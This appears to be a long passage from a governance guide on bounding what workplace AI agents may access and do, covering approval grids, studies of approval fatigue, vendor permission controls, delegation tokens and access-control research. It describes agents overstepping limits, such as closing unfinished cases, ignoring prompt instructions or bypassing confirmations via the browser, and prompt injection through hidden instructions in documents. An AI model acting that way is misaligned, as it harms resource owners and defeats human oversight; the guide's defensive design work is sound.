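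It can be hard to tell whether an action is reversible, because software attaches side effects to ordinary steps. In one of the guide's illustrative cases, a department designs an agent to draft replies to service requests and pass them to the right team, but some replies and transfers in the ticketing system automatically mark a case as resolved. During a busy period, the agent closes cases that nobody has finished, and staff have to reopen them. In the safer version, the agent cannot change a case's status, it is paused if it tries to close one, and staff have tested the procedure for reopening cases beforehand. Before an institution classes an action as reversible, it can run a similar test by having the agent do the action once on a test item, having someone undo it, and checking whether everything returned to its previous state.

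### The approval grid

The grid below, which is invented like the coordinator's university, combines impact and reversibility with ownership. "Draft" means preparing text or a proposal that only the coordinator sees. A "reversible change" is one she can undo completely and that nobody else is likely to have acted on in the meantime, such as adding a label or moving a message between her own folders.

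| Resource | Read | Draft | Reversible change | Send or share | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own mail, calendar entries and unshared files | None | None | None | User | User |
| Shared files in her folder, and meetings with guests | None | None | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| A colleague's calendar | Owner | Owner | Never | Never | Never |
| Shared archive | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner | Never |
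| Group repository | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Admissions mailbox | Owner | Owner | Owner | Never | Never |
| Student records | Owner | Owner | Never | Never | Never |

"None" means the agent needs no further approval once the university has approved it for the coordinator's account. "User" means the coordinator must approve the action. "Owner" means the resource's owner must approve it and the coordinator must have requested it, since the owner may allow a change that the coordinator doesn't want. "Never" means nobody can approve the action during a task unless the university first changes the rule.

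In the user's own mailbox, calendar and folders, the agent can read, draft and tidy without interrupting her. It needs her approval to delete anything, even though her mail program keeps deleted messages for a while, because an agent deletes in bulk and she may not notice a message is missing until the program has permanently removed it. She can approve a whole list of deletions at once, such as 40 old newsletters.

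Reading mail without approval still exposes the agent to prompt injection. The user can allow it partly because the agent needs her approval to send anything out.

The model rule forbids the agent to change shared items, but the people listed in the second row can approve a particular change. The colleagues who rely on a file can approve a change to it, and the organiser can approve a change to a meeting. The coordinator can therefore approve a new time for a meeting she called, but if somebody else called it, her agent can only draft a request. A new invitation from her calendar counts as sending and needs her approval.

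One written permission with an end date is enough for reading and drafting elsewhere, such as the one the head of admissions might give for listing new applications. Each change to the archive or the repository normally needs its own decision. Some cells are "Never" because a person can easily do the last step. For example, admissions staff can read the agent's draft reply to an applicant and send it by hand, so someone from that office sees every message sent in its name. Deleting from the archive is also "Never", because an error there may go unnoticed until the backups have expired.

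### Why the coordinator's click is not the owner's consent

Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for multi-step tasks in Microsoft 365, asks the user to approve certain actions. According to Microsoft's *Application card*, Cowork pauses and shows the user a preview before it sends an email, posts a message, schedules a meeting or modifies a file, and it adds a risk label to medium- and high-risk requests. Microsoft's notice to administrators, *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier*, also lists declining and rescheduling meetings and moving files. The user can allow the action once, cancel it, or choose "Don't ask again", which skips the question for similar actions until the conversation ends. Cowork cannot delete files or folders in OneDrive or SharePoint, and users cannot override this restriction.

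These checks would have stopped an email or file change the coordinator didn't want, but they are weaker when she approves actions in advance. If she chooses "Don't ask again" after a harmless note to a colleague, a later message in the same conversation could go to an external examiner without a preview. For recurring tasks, Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* says the user may have to give the required approvals during setup so that the task can run unattended, in which case she would be approving messages before they are written.

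The user gives all of these approvals. Cowork works within her existing permissions, which let her edit the department's archive as well as her own notes. If Cowork proposes a change to an old policy in the archive, she can approve it, and Cowork will make it without notifying the head of department.

Her click shows that a person saw the request and wanted it carried out, but like her approval at the sign-in screen, it gives only the user's consent. Confirming the same action twice does not give her more authority. She also knows less than the owner about what depends on the file, and because she wants the task finished, she is badly placed to check whether it should happen.

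An owner therefore needs a separate channel for giving approval. The coordinator's agent could prepare a request that names the file, shows the old and new text, and gives the reason for the change. The head of department would then answer in a system that verifies his identity. The agent should not rely on an email in the coordinator's inbox saying that he has agreed, because a stranger could have written it. If he doesn't answer, the agent should leave the file unchanged.

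Approvals also go out of date. Zhou and Zhang point out that a changed contact or a withdrawn approval can invalidate a message that is waiting to be sent. If the coordinator approves a letter to one examiner and the agent then changes the recipient or the text, the agent should have to ask again.

### What people do with approval requests

The grid works only if people read requests before they approve them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term *approval fatigue* for what happens when an agent asks so often that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers, and much of the evidence comes from programming.

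Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the high rate could be harmless. To test whether people notice a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

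The decline is consistent with fatigue, but repetition can't be the whole explanation, because most testers let the command through even early in a session. Some may not have understood it, and others may have stopped reading such prompts long before the study. They also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

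Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approving requests defeated the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

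Nearly all of the same people (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, while 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 23.4% would never allow it. The grid makes roughly the same distinction between reading and deleting. But 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, which would rule out the coordinator's whole project. These were programmers thinking about coding agents, which seldom need anyone's email, so this figure may be a poor guide to what people who want help with an inbox would allow. Still, it suggests that many of the coordinator's colleagues would be uneasy about an agent reading what they write to her.

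Yan's experiment is closer to her work. It involved 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, calendar, travel and shopping tasks. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three arrangements:

| Arrangement | How the agent got permission | Average share of excess actions blocked |
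|---|---|---:|
| Asking every time | The user decided on all 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Automated review | A model let 8 actions through and referred 10 to the user | 53.9% |
| Rules set in advance | The user chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action | about 40% |

Users in the third group wrote their rules in advance, but they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and so put off most decisions until the agent made its request. They then usually agreed, and they approved by hand 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group. For private information, "never" would have blocked every excess action without stopping any necessary one, but only 10 of the 35 users chose it. People reported a strong sense of control under all three arrangements, including the one that protected them least.

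Not every approval in this study was a mistake. Among users who decided on every action, 30 of 34 agreed to let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. It is more worrying that 12 of 34 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, although no real timesheet was at risk. Users in the third group saw only the requests that their own rules had referred back to them, so the experiment can't explain why they approved so many.

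The most useful finding for the grid is that "ask" leaves the decision for later. If an institution nervous about agents wrote "User" in every cell, the grid would look strict, but each decision would fall to a busy person who would probably agree. "None" and "Never" settle the matter in advance. Claude Code has a category similar to "Never", which Anthropic calls hard denies. An organisation can use it to list actions that the automated check won't approve even when a user requests them.

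People also turn off approval prompts when they get them too often. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A coordinator who gets too many prompts may do the same, and the agent would then send messages without asking.

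### Fewer prompts without less protection

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), by Alexandra Michael and Franziska Roesner, examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. According to Yan's summary, current products often make people choose between repeated approvals and an automated review they can't inspect. In Anthropic's test, automated review blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw. In Yan's study, it did no better than asking every time. The model correctly referred all seven excess actions to users, who then approved 46% of them, whereas Anthropic's check can refuse an action itself.

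Approval by an automated check still does not count as the head of department's consent, any more than the coordinator's approval does. The check may not detect that a file belongs to the archive unless somebody has given it that information. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated checks of this kind would become the default in most of its apps on individual and team plans, so a university that relies on the user's approval has to confirm that its product still requires that approval.

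A system can also learn from past answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), by Yuhao Wu and colleagues, asked people to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant and studied what influenced their decisions about data, in order to predict later ones. Yan suggests a more limited version, in which the system proposes a rule for a recipient after the user repeatedly approves messages to them, and the user then confirms the rule. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the person may just have been tired. The coordinator could reasonably accept a rule for routine notes to a close colleague, but if she approved 50 messages without reading them, the system would learn to send messages she hadn't read.

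It may also help to ask about larger decisions. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of that difference must arise because a plan contains more to disagree with. Still, the coordinator can judge a plan such as "label 60 newsletters, then delete the 43 from before 2025", but not the technical name of a mail command. The request should also show who else can see the items and how long she has to restore them. If she refuses, the agent needs to know whether she objects to this one deletion or to deleting newsletters at all, a distinction that Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to offer. Otherwise it may propose nearly the same thing again.

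### Thirty prompts or ten

Suppose the coordinator's agent takes 120 actions on an ordinary day. Of these, 90 are reads and 20 are reversible changes, all in her own space. It also sends 8 messages in her name and makes 2 changes to shared resources: a correction to the timetable template in the group repository and a new file in the archive.

| Kind of action | Number | Prompts if it asks about every change | Prompts under the grid |
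|---|---:|---:|---|
| Reads | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversible changes | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Sent messages | 8 | 8 | 8 to the coordinator |
| Changes to shared resources | 2 | 2 | 2 to the owners |
| **Total** | **120** | **30** | **10** |

The coordinator answers 8 requests a day instead of 30. This would save her only about three minutes a day at the pace of the people in Yan's study who decided on every action, who spent about 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or 8 seconds each. The larger benefit is that each remaining request concerns something she can't easily undo, so she has more reason to read it. Whether she will is uncertain. Anthropic measured the effect of many prompts within one session, and its figures don't show how well people recover their attention overnight.

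In return, she gives up the chance to see 20 changes a day before they happen, or 4,400 over a year of 220 working days. If the agent got 1% of them wrong, there would be 44 errors. With the longer list, she would stop about 6 of them if she noticed mistakes at the rate of Anthropic's testers, and about 26 if she did as well as the people in Yan's study who decided on every action. Both rates come from other tasks, so the true number could lie outside that range, but either way, with the shorter list she would miss some errors that she would otherwise have prevented.

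Most of these errors would be trivial, such as a message with the wrong label. The dangerous ones are changes that nobody notices, because the user can't undo a change she doesn't know about. A filter that hides the examiners' mail is reversible, but it could still make her miss a deadline. The university could take filters out of the reversible column and give her a daily list of the other changes, with a way to undo each one. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52.3% of practitioners already check an agent's work after it has finished. Reviewing a list at the end of the day is easier than answering 20 interruptions, though she can get tired of reviewing lists too.

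Under either arrangement, the agent does not ask her about the 90 reads. If it opens the letter about the student's illness while looking for something else, she will find out only if the information appears in a message she has to approve.

This also gives the owners extra work. Two requests a day are no burden, but if 20 people in the department had agents like hers and all the requests went to the same person, he would get 40 a day and would soon be approving them as quickly as anyone else. The timetable correction might also wait until the next morning. He could reduce the load by giving standing permission for routine changes, such as adding a file to a folder for incoming documents, while still approving each edit to anything already in the archive.

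## Turning the boundary into technical limits

Under the approval grid, the coordinator's agent needs somebody's approval to send a message or change the archive. Software outside the agent has to block unapproved actions so that this rule holds even when the agent makes a mistake. The actions it can block depend a good deal on the account the agent signs in with.

### Three kinds of access

Microsoft's documentation for Agent 365, a system for managing agents in Microsoft 365, describes three kinds of access. It covers a preview from May 2026, so the details may change.

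With *delegated access*, the agent acts for a user. Microsoft calls this access ephemeral and ties it to the time of the request. If the registrar took away the coordinator's access to student records, her agent should lose it too. But if she moved to a job that gave her access to the finance system, the agent would also gain that access, as far as its scopes allowed.

An administrator can grant an *application* its own permissions, and it can work when nobody is signed in. A university might use one to file every department's invoices overnight. The application can access whatever the administrator allowed, regardless of who is using it. A clerk who may open only one department's invoices could therefore use it to get information from other departments' invoices, unless it is designed to check the clerk's permissions.

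An agent can also have a *user account of its own*. It then uses Teams, Outlook and SharePoint under its own name and can open only what people share with it. Microsoft describes this access as "persistent, accumulative".

The agent's access grows because people share something for one task and rarely take it back. Suppose the coordinator shares her mailbox with the agent in September, the head of admissions adds the admissions mailbox in October, and the project leader adds the group repository in November. By December, the agent can open 26,000 items, although none of the three tasks needed more than 14,000. Nobody has made an obvious mistake, because each person knows only about their own share. People can also give the agent material without changing any permissions. Microsoft notes that any user can upload a file or forward an email to such an agent, which may later refer to it when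 answering somebody else.

| | Delegated access | Application permissions | Agent's own user account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reach** | What the user can open at the time, within the token's scopes | What an administrator has granted | What people have shared with the account so far |
| **Logs** | The user's name, and the agent's if the service records it | The application's name, and the requester's if the application records it | The agent's name, and the requester's if the agent's software records it |
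| **Revocation** | The user or an administrator ends the connection | An administrator removes the permission, which affects everyone who uses the application | An administrator disables the account, or each owner withdraws their own share |

The row on reach is based on Microsoft's description. The other two rows follow from whose credential the agent presents, and individual products may keep better records.

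Microsoft applies many of its existing security policies to agent accounts. Conditional access can limit when and from where an account signs in, information barriers keep specified groups apart, and sensitivity labels mark documents that need careful handling. But Agent 365 doesn't control what another company's agent does with a document after opening it. If the agent lacks the required controls, the IT department can block it.

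Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) also announced agent identities, access management and auditing for Workspace Studio, a tool for building automations without code.

Ending an agent's access doesn't recover what it has already read. Zhou and Zhang point out that a stored result can remain after an agent loses access to its source, and that a second agent may continue its part of a job after the first has changed its plan. So if the head of admissions withdraws her permission, the coordinator must also check whether the agent kept any summaries of applicants' letters and whether it passed work to anything else.

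When an agent helps with one person's inbox, delegated access can expose less than an agent account that several offices have used for a year, but only if the token's scopes exclude everything else the user can open.

### Tokens that identify both user and agent

When an agent uses delegated access, a service may record the agent's changes under the user's name alone. An *on-behalf-of token* can solve this by identifying both the user whose permissions apply and the agent making the call.

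OAuth has an extension for this called token exchange. In the coordinator's case, it could work as follows:

1. She signs in and approves the agent.
2. The agent's software presents two credentials to the sign-in server, one for her and one for itself.
3. The server issues a new token with the coordinator as its *subject* and the agent as its *actor*.
4. The mail service checks the token, applies the coordinator's permissions and the token's scope, and can record both names.

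When a token names both a person and her agent, a service can apply different rules to each. It could let the coordinator delete a message from the admissions mailbox by hand but refuse the same deletion when the token lists an agent as the actor. If the token named only the coordinator, the service couldn't use it to distinguish the two requests.

The token doesn't prove that the head of admissions has consented, since only the coordinator approved it. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) notes that an OAuth token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it, even if circumstances change. It adds that if one agent passes part of a task to another, which passes part of that to a third, the system may need several nested tokens. For example, the coordinator's mail agent might ask a translation agent to deal with a letter in Portuguese, and the mail service would need to trace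 the second agent's request back to her.

### What scopes can and can't separate

Microsoft Graph is the interface that lets outside software read and change data in Microsoft 365. It has separate permissions for a signed-in user's own mailbox and for mailboxes that others have shared with her. It also has separate permissions for her own files and for all the files she can open. Google Drive has one permission, `drive.file`, for files that the user picks, and another for all files.

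| Permission | What it opens for the coordinator's agent | What it doesn't separate |
|---|---|---|
| `Mail.Read` | Her own mailbox | Her newsletters and the students' letters |
| `Mail.Read.Shared` | Her own mailbox and those that others have shared with her | Her mail and the admissions office's |
| `Files.Read` | Her own files | The 1,860 unshared files and the 240 shared ones |
| `Files.Read.All` | Every file she can open | Her folder, the archive and the group repository |
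| `drive.file` | Files that the agent's application created or that she picked for it | Shared and unshared files, if she picks both |
| `drive` | Everything in Drive that she can open | Her folder, the archive and the group repository |

`Mail.Read` comes close to the model rule's "mailbox that the university assigned to the coordinator", at least where the admissions mailbox is technically a separate mailbox. `Files.Read` fits less well because it covers files according to whose storage holds them. None of these permissions separates files that only the coordinator uses from files in her folder that her colleagues rely on. Likewise, a permission to change calendar entries covers both a reminder to buy train tickets and a meeting with twelve guests. Those distinctions require a further check on each item.

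With `drive.file`, the user chooses files one at a time, so the agent starts without access to any, as it does with Wagner's working folder. It can't help her find a document whose location she has forgotten. Choosing a file also doesn't show that it belongs to her. If she chooses the department's minutes, she gives the agent access to a shared record.

The names can be misleading when an application uses its own permissions. `Mail.Read` then lets it read every mailbox in the organisation by default, although an administrator can restrict it to particular mailboxes through Exchange, Microsoft's mail system. For SharePoint files, an administrator can choose `Sites.Selected`, which gives the application access to no sites at first, and then add the ones it needs. A university could use these limits to give an agent access to only the coordinator's mailbox, but an administrator would have to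 set this up.

Providers occasionally change what a permission covers, so an administrator should read the current definition before approving a permission, and then ask the agent to open a harmless test item outside the intended area. If the agent succeeds, the permission is too broad, even if its name suggests otherwise.

### Google's rules for agents

Besides adding scopes, Google announced the general release of two connections for AI agents in *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (24 November 2026). MCP servers run by Google give agents in the cloud ready-made tools for Gmail, Drive, Calendar and other Workspace services. The Workspace CLI, a command-line program, is for agents that run on a user's own machine or in a similar local environment. Google says both have built-in user confirmations, audit logs and controls for administrators.

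Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* reports that agents will have to use one of these connections from 1 February 2027. Conventional applications may continue to use Google's REST APIs, the general-purpose interfaces that software has normally used to reach Workspace. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods* quotes Google as saying that REST APIs were for "human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent." When an agent acts quickly and chooses its own steps, a valid token is weaker evidence that the user wanted each step.

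An agent that ignores the deadline may keep working, but Google will limit it to its free-tier quotas, even if the developer pays for more (Gerke, *Google zieht die Zügel an*). The agent would also breach Google's terms, which allow Google to restrict the tool's access or suspend the account (Smith, 2026, *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*).

The reports differ on which emails need confirmation. Help Net Security says confirmation is needed for sending emails, changing who can open a Drive file and making bulk edits. Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026) also lists sharing changes and bulk edits, but includes only emails sent outside the organisation. It adds that the customer's administrators set the policies for these confirmations. If a university required confirmation only for external emails, the coordinator's agent could send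 the wrong message to her head of department without asking her. Neither report lists moving a single meeting, which could leave the seminar without a room.

As with Microsoft's Cowork, the confirmation comes from the user and doesn't replace the owner's consent.

The tools that Google leaves out also limit what an agent can do. Smith reports that the public Gmail server lets an agent search and read mail, write drafts, apply labels and move messages to the trash, but not send anything. The Drive server lets it create and copy files and upload new versions, but not move, rename, share or trash them. These limits don't match the coordinator's grid very well. An agent using the Drive server couldn't delete the minutes from her shared archive, but if her own access allowed it, the agent could upload a new version over them, which is harder to notice than a deletion.

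Which tools are missing also depends on the product. Google has tools for sending, replying to and forwarding mail but reserves them for partners, and Smith notes that Anthropic advertises these functions in its own Workspace connector. If one agent can't send mail, a university can't assume the same of another agent using the same service.

Google plans to let administrators and users stop outside agents from retrieving chosen emails, files and folders, Help Net Security and Mynavi News report. This is the most relevant feature for separating the coordinator's own resources from everyone else's, but it isn't available yet. With it, she might keep the students' letters in a folder her agent couldn't open. Google also plans time-limited approvals. For now, it checks agents' requests against the organisation's permissions, classification labels and data loss prevention rules, which stop certain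 kinds of sensitive information from leaving the organisation. These controls mainly concern who can open a file and how sensitive it is, so a request to change an ordinary timetable in the group repository could pass all of them even if the agent shouldn't make that change.

Outside agents will have to use their own OAuth client ID, which a provider uses to recognise a piece of software. Administrators can then tell agents apart from other applications and block them. According to Smith, developers tick a box to declare that a client is for an agent, and the terms forbid disguising an agent. An agent that works through the coordinator's browser after she has logged in doesn't use either of Google's new connections, so it could avoid their confirmations and logs.

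Help Net Security reports that the new terms also require an agent's provider to delete users' data when someone disconnects the tool or revokes its access, and let it keep material such as memory indexes for no more than 30 days. These requirements are useful after access is withdrawn, but they are a contract between Google and the provider, and the coordinator can't see whether the provider has complied.

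The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports a backlash from business customers and developers, who complained that the controls could make agents harder to build. Small developers have some reason to object if larger competitors can send mail and they can't. Still, the rules put confirmation and logging in a service that the agent doesn't run, which is where a university would want them. The coordinator's permission ends on 31 January 2027, a day before the deadline, so if her university uses Google Workspace, whoever renews the permission should ask which connection the agent now uses.

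### Limits on particular folders

Box, which stores files for organisations, has announced controls closer to the model rule. Help Net Security's *Box expands enterprise AI governance with new agent security features* reports that administrators can let outside agents create files only in approved folders and move content only to specific ones, and can stop them from sharing anything externally. These limits apply to agents such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini when they connect through Box's MCP server.

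If the coordinator's files were in Box, the university could approve one of her folders for creating and moving files. Her agent could put a summary there but couldn't add it to the department's signed minutes, even though she could do so herself.

Box's announced folder limits apply to creating and moving files. For reading and searching, Box describes a separate control that excludes content with a chosen classification. If an administrator only approved one folder for writing, the agent might still be able to read the archive. To prevent that, the university would have to classify the archive's files and exclude that class, or give the agent an account that can't open the archive. These details come from Box's own announcement, so a university should test the controls before relying on them.

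### An agent between its user and its resource

The products described so far attach limits to a token, a tool or a folder. Ibrahim and Li, of Huawei, propose combining the user's permission and the agent's working area in a single decision. They build on *relationship-based access control*, in which software decides who may open something from facts such as "Bob is a viewer of this folder" and "this document is in that folder". The software stores these facts as a graph and answers a request by looking for a path through it.

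Ibrahim and Li add agents to the graph. To open a resource, an agent must meet two conditions:

- It has an active session in a *scope* that covers the resource. They use the word for an area of the organisation's resources, such as a department or project, rather than for a token's permissions.
- A person who may open the resource has delegated to the agent, either directly or through other agents.

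For a given resource, write *S* for the set of agents that meet the first condition and *D* for the set that meet the second. The agents that may open it are

*S ∩ D*,

the agents in both sets. People's own access stays exactly as it was, so an organisation can add these conditions to its existing permissions without rewriting them.

The paper illustrates this with a user called Bob:

1. Bob delegates to agent1 for one hour.
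2. The system creates a session for agent1 and places it in the scope org/eng, which covers the engineering department.
3. A folder that contains a design document belongs to the same scope.
4. Bob is a viewer of that folder.
5. Agent1 may therefore view the folder, because it is working in the right scope and its delegation comes from someone with permission.

When the hour is up, the second condition fails and agent1 loses access. It also loses access if somebody removes its session from org/eng, even though Bob can still open the folder himself.

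Ibrahim and Li prove that, in any system that meets their assumptions, an agent gets access only if there is a person with permission, an unbroken chain of valid delegations from that person, and a session in the right scope. The proof covers the access decision, but it can't guarantee that every program requests one before opening a file.

They also consider a design document that contains a hidden instruction to push a repository's contents to the live system. The agent reading the document has been delegated permission only to view documents, so although the instruction may influence what it tries to do, its attempt to reach the repository fails. If the coordinator's agent met a similar instruction in an applicant's letter, it still couldn't open student records.

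Bob is a viewer of his folder, but not necessarily its owner. Likewise, the coordinator can open the shared archive but can't decide whether an agent may work there. If the software added her agent to the archive's scope at her request, the agent would meet both conditions without the head of department's consent. Ibrahim and Li allow scopes to come from the user's choices or from other trusted parts of the system. A university should use the second option for shared resources and let only a resource's owner add an agent to its scope.

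Their framework also includes *group delegation*, which is valid only if several people authorise it. Access to the archive, for example, could require authorisation from both the coordinator and the head of department. Other kinds of delegation expire at a set time, apply only under certain conditions, or limit how many times one agent may pass the task to another. If that number were zero, the coordinator's mail agent could not pass its authority to a translation agent.

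#### What the tests measured

Ibrahim and Li tested how much their extra conditions slow down access decisions. They generated artificial organisations with structures modelled on Google Drive and Slack, a workplace chat service, and compared ordinary permissions with the same permissions plus agents, sessions and delegations. The largest Drive test had 1,000 users and about 786,000 stored relationships. In each case, they ran 1,000 operations on a computer with 16 GB of memory. With agents added, one operation in five changed the stored relationships, to imitate delegations being added and removed.

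In the largest Drive test, the median time for a decision rose from 5.30 to 6.83 milliseconds. The average more than doubled because a small number of decisions took much longer. Memory use was at most 20% higher than without the agents. The median time to record a new delegation and session stayed below 10 milliseconds in every test.

Checking the coordinator's 120 daily actions at 7 milliseconds each would take less than a second a day. Even a much slower system would take less of her time than reading one approval request. Delay is therefore a poor reason for a university to leave the checks out.

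The tests don't show whether the approach would prevent mistakes in an office. Ibrahim and Li checked by hand whether a small set of decisions was correct, but they didn't run real agents on people's mail or ask administrators to set up scopes. At a university with a messy archive, deciding which folders belong in which scope might take far longer than installing the software. If somebody put the admissions mailbox in the coordinator's personal area by mistake, the system would enforce that incorrect assignment.

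### The full rule

The coordinator's boundary has more parts than Ibrahim and Li's two conditions, because the grid also distinguishes between actions and requires some approvals. For a user *u*, an agent *a*, an action *x* and a resource *r*, the whole rule is

*Allow(u, a, x, r) = P ∧ S ∧ M ∧ C*,

where ∧ means "and", and each letter stands for a question with a yes-or-no answer:

- *P*, user permission: may the user do this to the resource herself?
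- *S*, agent scope: is the resource in the area where this agent may work?
- *M*, permitted action: does the rule let the agent do this kind of thing there?
- *C*, required approval: has everyone whose approval is necessary approved this particular action? If none is necessary, the answer is yes.

A single "no" stops the action. The owner's consent affects *S*, because only the owner can add a shared resource to the agent's area, and it affects *C* wherever the grid has "Owner".

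Suppose the head of admissions has let the agent read new messages in her office's mailbox and list them by course. The coordinator then types, "Clear out the old things I don't need and deal with anything urgent," and the agent proposes three actions:

| Proposed action | *P* | *S* | *M* | *C* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 43 old newsletters from her own mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only after she approves the list | Waits for her |
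| Send an applicant a reply from the admissions mailbox | Yes | Yes | No | Not considered | Refused |
| Delete old minutes from the shared archive | Yes | No | No | Not considered | Refused |

The answer to *P* is "yes" all three times because the coordinator could do each of these things by hand. An agent with unrestricted delegated access might therefore do all three. The other conditions let it prepare the first action but block the other two, and her clicking "approve" would not change that. The answer to *P* would be "no", and the action would fail, if the agent tried to move an appointment in her colleague's calendar, which she can see but not change.

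The software needs reliable information to answer these questions. For *S*, it needs a list of the resources in the agent's area. To tell the 240 shared files from the rest of the folder, it also has to check, at the time of the action, who can open each file, because a file that was private last week may be shared today. If it can't get an answer, it should treat the answer as "no" and tell the coordinator why. That will sometimes block a harmless change when a service is down, but she can make it by hand or try again later.

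### Where software can make the checks

Zhou and Zhang survey recent research on controlling what agents can access and sort it into four groups. The first derives rules from written policies, tasks and users' preferences. The second establishes who the agent acts for and what authority it has received. The third checks each action at the point where it would take effect, and the fourth controls where information may go after the agent has read it. The coordinator's university would need methods from all four. The rule about her mailbox is useless if the mail service can't identify her agent, and a correctly identified agent can still mention a student's illness in the wrong message.

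Several of the systems in the survey deal with problems the coordinator would meet:

- **An approval that drifts from the action.** With SUDP, the user approves a standard description of an operation. A separate custodian keeps the credentials, checks the approval and carries out only the matching operation. If the agent changed the recipient of an approved letter, the custodian should refuse to send it.
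- **An address from the wrong place.** ToolFence checks where the sensitive details of a tool call came from. A university could accept a recipient's address from its directory but refuse one that the agent had found in an applicant's letter.
- **A name that points to a different file.** ZTAC identifies the actual target before it decides, then checks again when the action happens that the agent is acting on that target. This would help if two folders were both called "Minutes" and only one belonged to the coordinator.
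- **An agent in the browser.** ceLLMate intercepts the browser's web requests, so it can check actions that never pass through an agent's official tools.

Zhou and Zhang note that a check based on an agent's earlier actions works only if the monitor has observed those actions, and that a system which interprets an application's commands needs an accurate model of that application. In the Government of Canada's example, a reply also closed a case, and a check that recognised the command only as "reply" would have allowed it.

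They also distinguish information that may influence a decision from information that can authorise one. The agent can get an external examiner's address from the university's directory, but the listing doesn't authorise it to send him a student's record.

### Why a prompt is not enough

Typing "Use only my own mailbox and never touch the archive" is far easier than setting up these checks. A capable agent will usually follow such an instruction, though Summer Yue's agent did not.

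An instruction in a prompt affects which actions the model proposes. If the model forgets or misunderstands it, or gives more weight to something it reads later, the agent may still propose deleting the minutes. If the agent has full access to the archive and nothing else checks the proposal, it will then delete them. Ibrahim and Li conclude that instructions alone can't reliably prevent prompt injection once an agent has powerful tools, and they argue for fixed rules outside the model.

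A separate check looks up whether the archive is in the agent's area. It doesn't process the applicant's letter, so nothing in the letter, however urgent, can change the result. Administrators can test the check by submitting forbidden requests and confirming that it rejects them. They can also test an instruction in a prompt, but a hundred successes don't guarantee that the model will respond correctly to differently worded text in a much longer session.

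The check can also fail because somebody entered the wrong folder, left another route into the archive open, or gave the agent a credential that lets it change the rule. An administrator can look for and correct these faults, and the agent shouldn't have permission to edit its own limits.

The coordinator should still put the boundary in the prompt, to help the agent choose a workable plan and not spend ten minutes preparing to reorganise an archive it can't change. A prompt can also express limits that no current permission captures. For instance, the model rule lets the agent use what it reads only for the task at hand, but the mail service can't distinguish opening a student's letter to find an exam date from opening it out of curiosity about his illness. The service can block an unapproved message that would disclose the illness, but it is much harder for software to determine whether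 the agent had a good reason to open the letter.

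## Checking what the agent can reach, and keeping the boundary current

The records behind the technical limits can become wrong even if nobody changes the agent. If a colleague shares a folder with the coordinator, or the coordinator moves to another office and keeps her old access, an agent that uses her permissions may be able to open something nobody considered when the university approved the agent.

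Somebody therefore has to check the boundary before the agent starts work, and again at intervals:

1. List what the account opens.
2. Compare the list with the written rule.
3. Remove or block the difference.
4. Test the result with marked dummy files outside the boundary.
5. Read the logs.
6. Set a date on which the access ends.
7. Repeat the check when the user changes job or the agent gains a tool.

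The first step tends to produce a longer list than the user expects, largely because of oversharing.

### How oversharing arises

*Oversharing* means permissions on files or sites that are wider than anyone now intends. It often starts with a sensible decision. Suppose the coordinator has to get a list of exam arrangements to twelve invigilators by two o'clock. Entering twelve names takes time, so she creates a link that works for everyone at the university, then forgets about it after the exam.

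A shared site can also be left with nobody to look after it, and administrators then call it *orphaned*. For example, a project team sets up a site, the project finishes and its leader takes a job elsewhere. The members can still open everything, but nobody is left to remove people who no longer need access or to tell the IT department whether it can delete the site.

Employees accumulate access from previous roles because they report missing access the same day but have no reason to complain about access they no longer need. According to ITWeb's *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot*, an article promoting an assessment service, permissions often last longer than the business decisions that created them.

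An agent doesn't have to get around any control to find this material. Microsoft tells administrators that Copilot and agents "respect existing permissions, sharing settings, and policies", which means an agent can also use permissions that were granted by mistake. The University of Oregon's *Responsible Use Guidelines for Microsoft Copilot* make the same point to users, and ask them to report any sensitive information they find that they don't think they should be able to see. This helps only when someone sees the information and realises they shouldn't have access to it.

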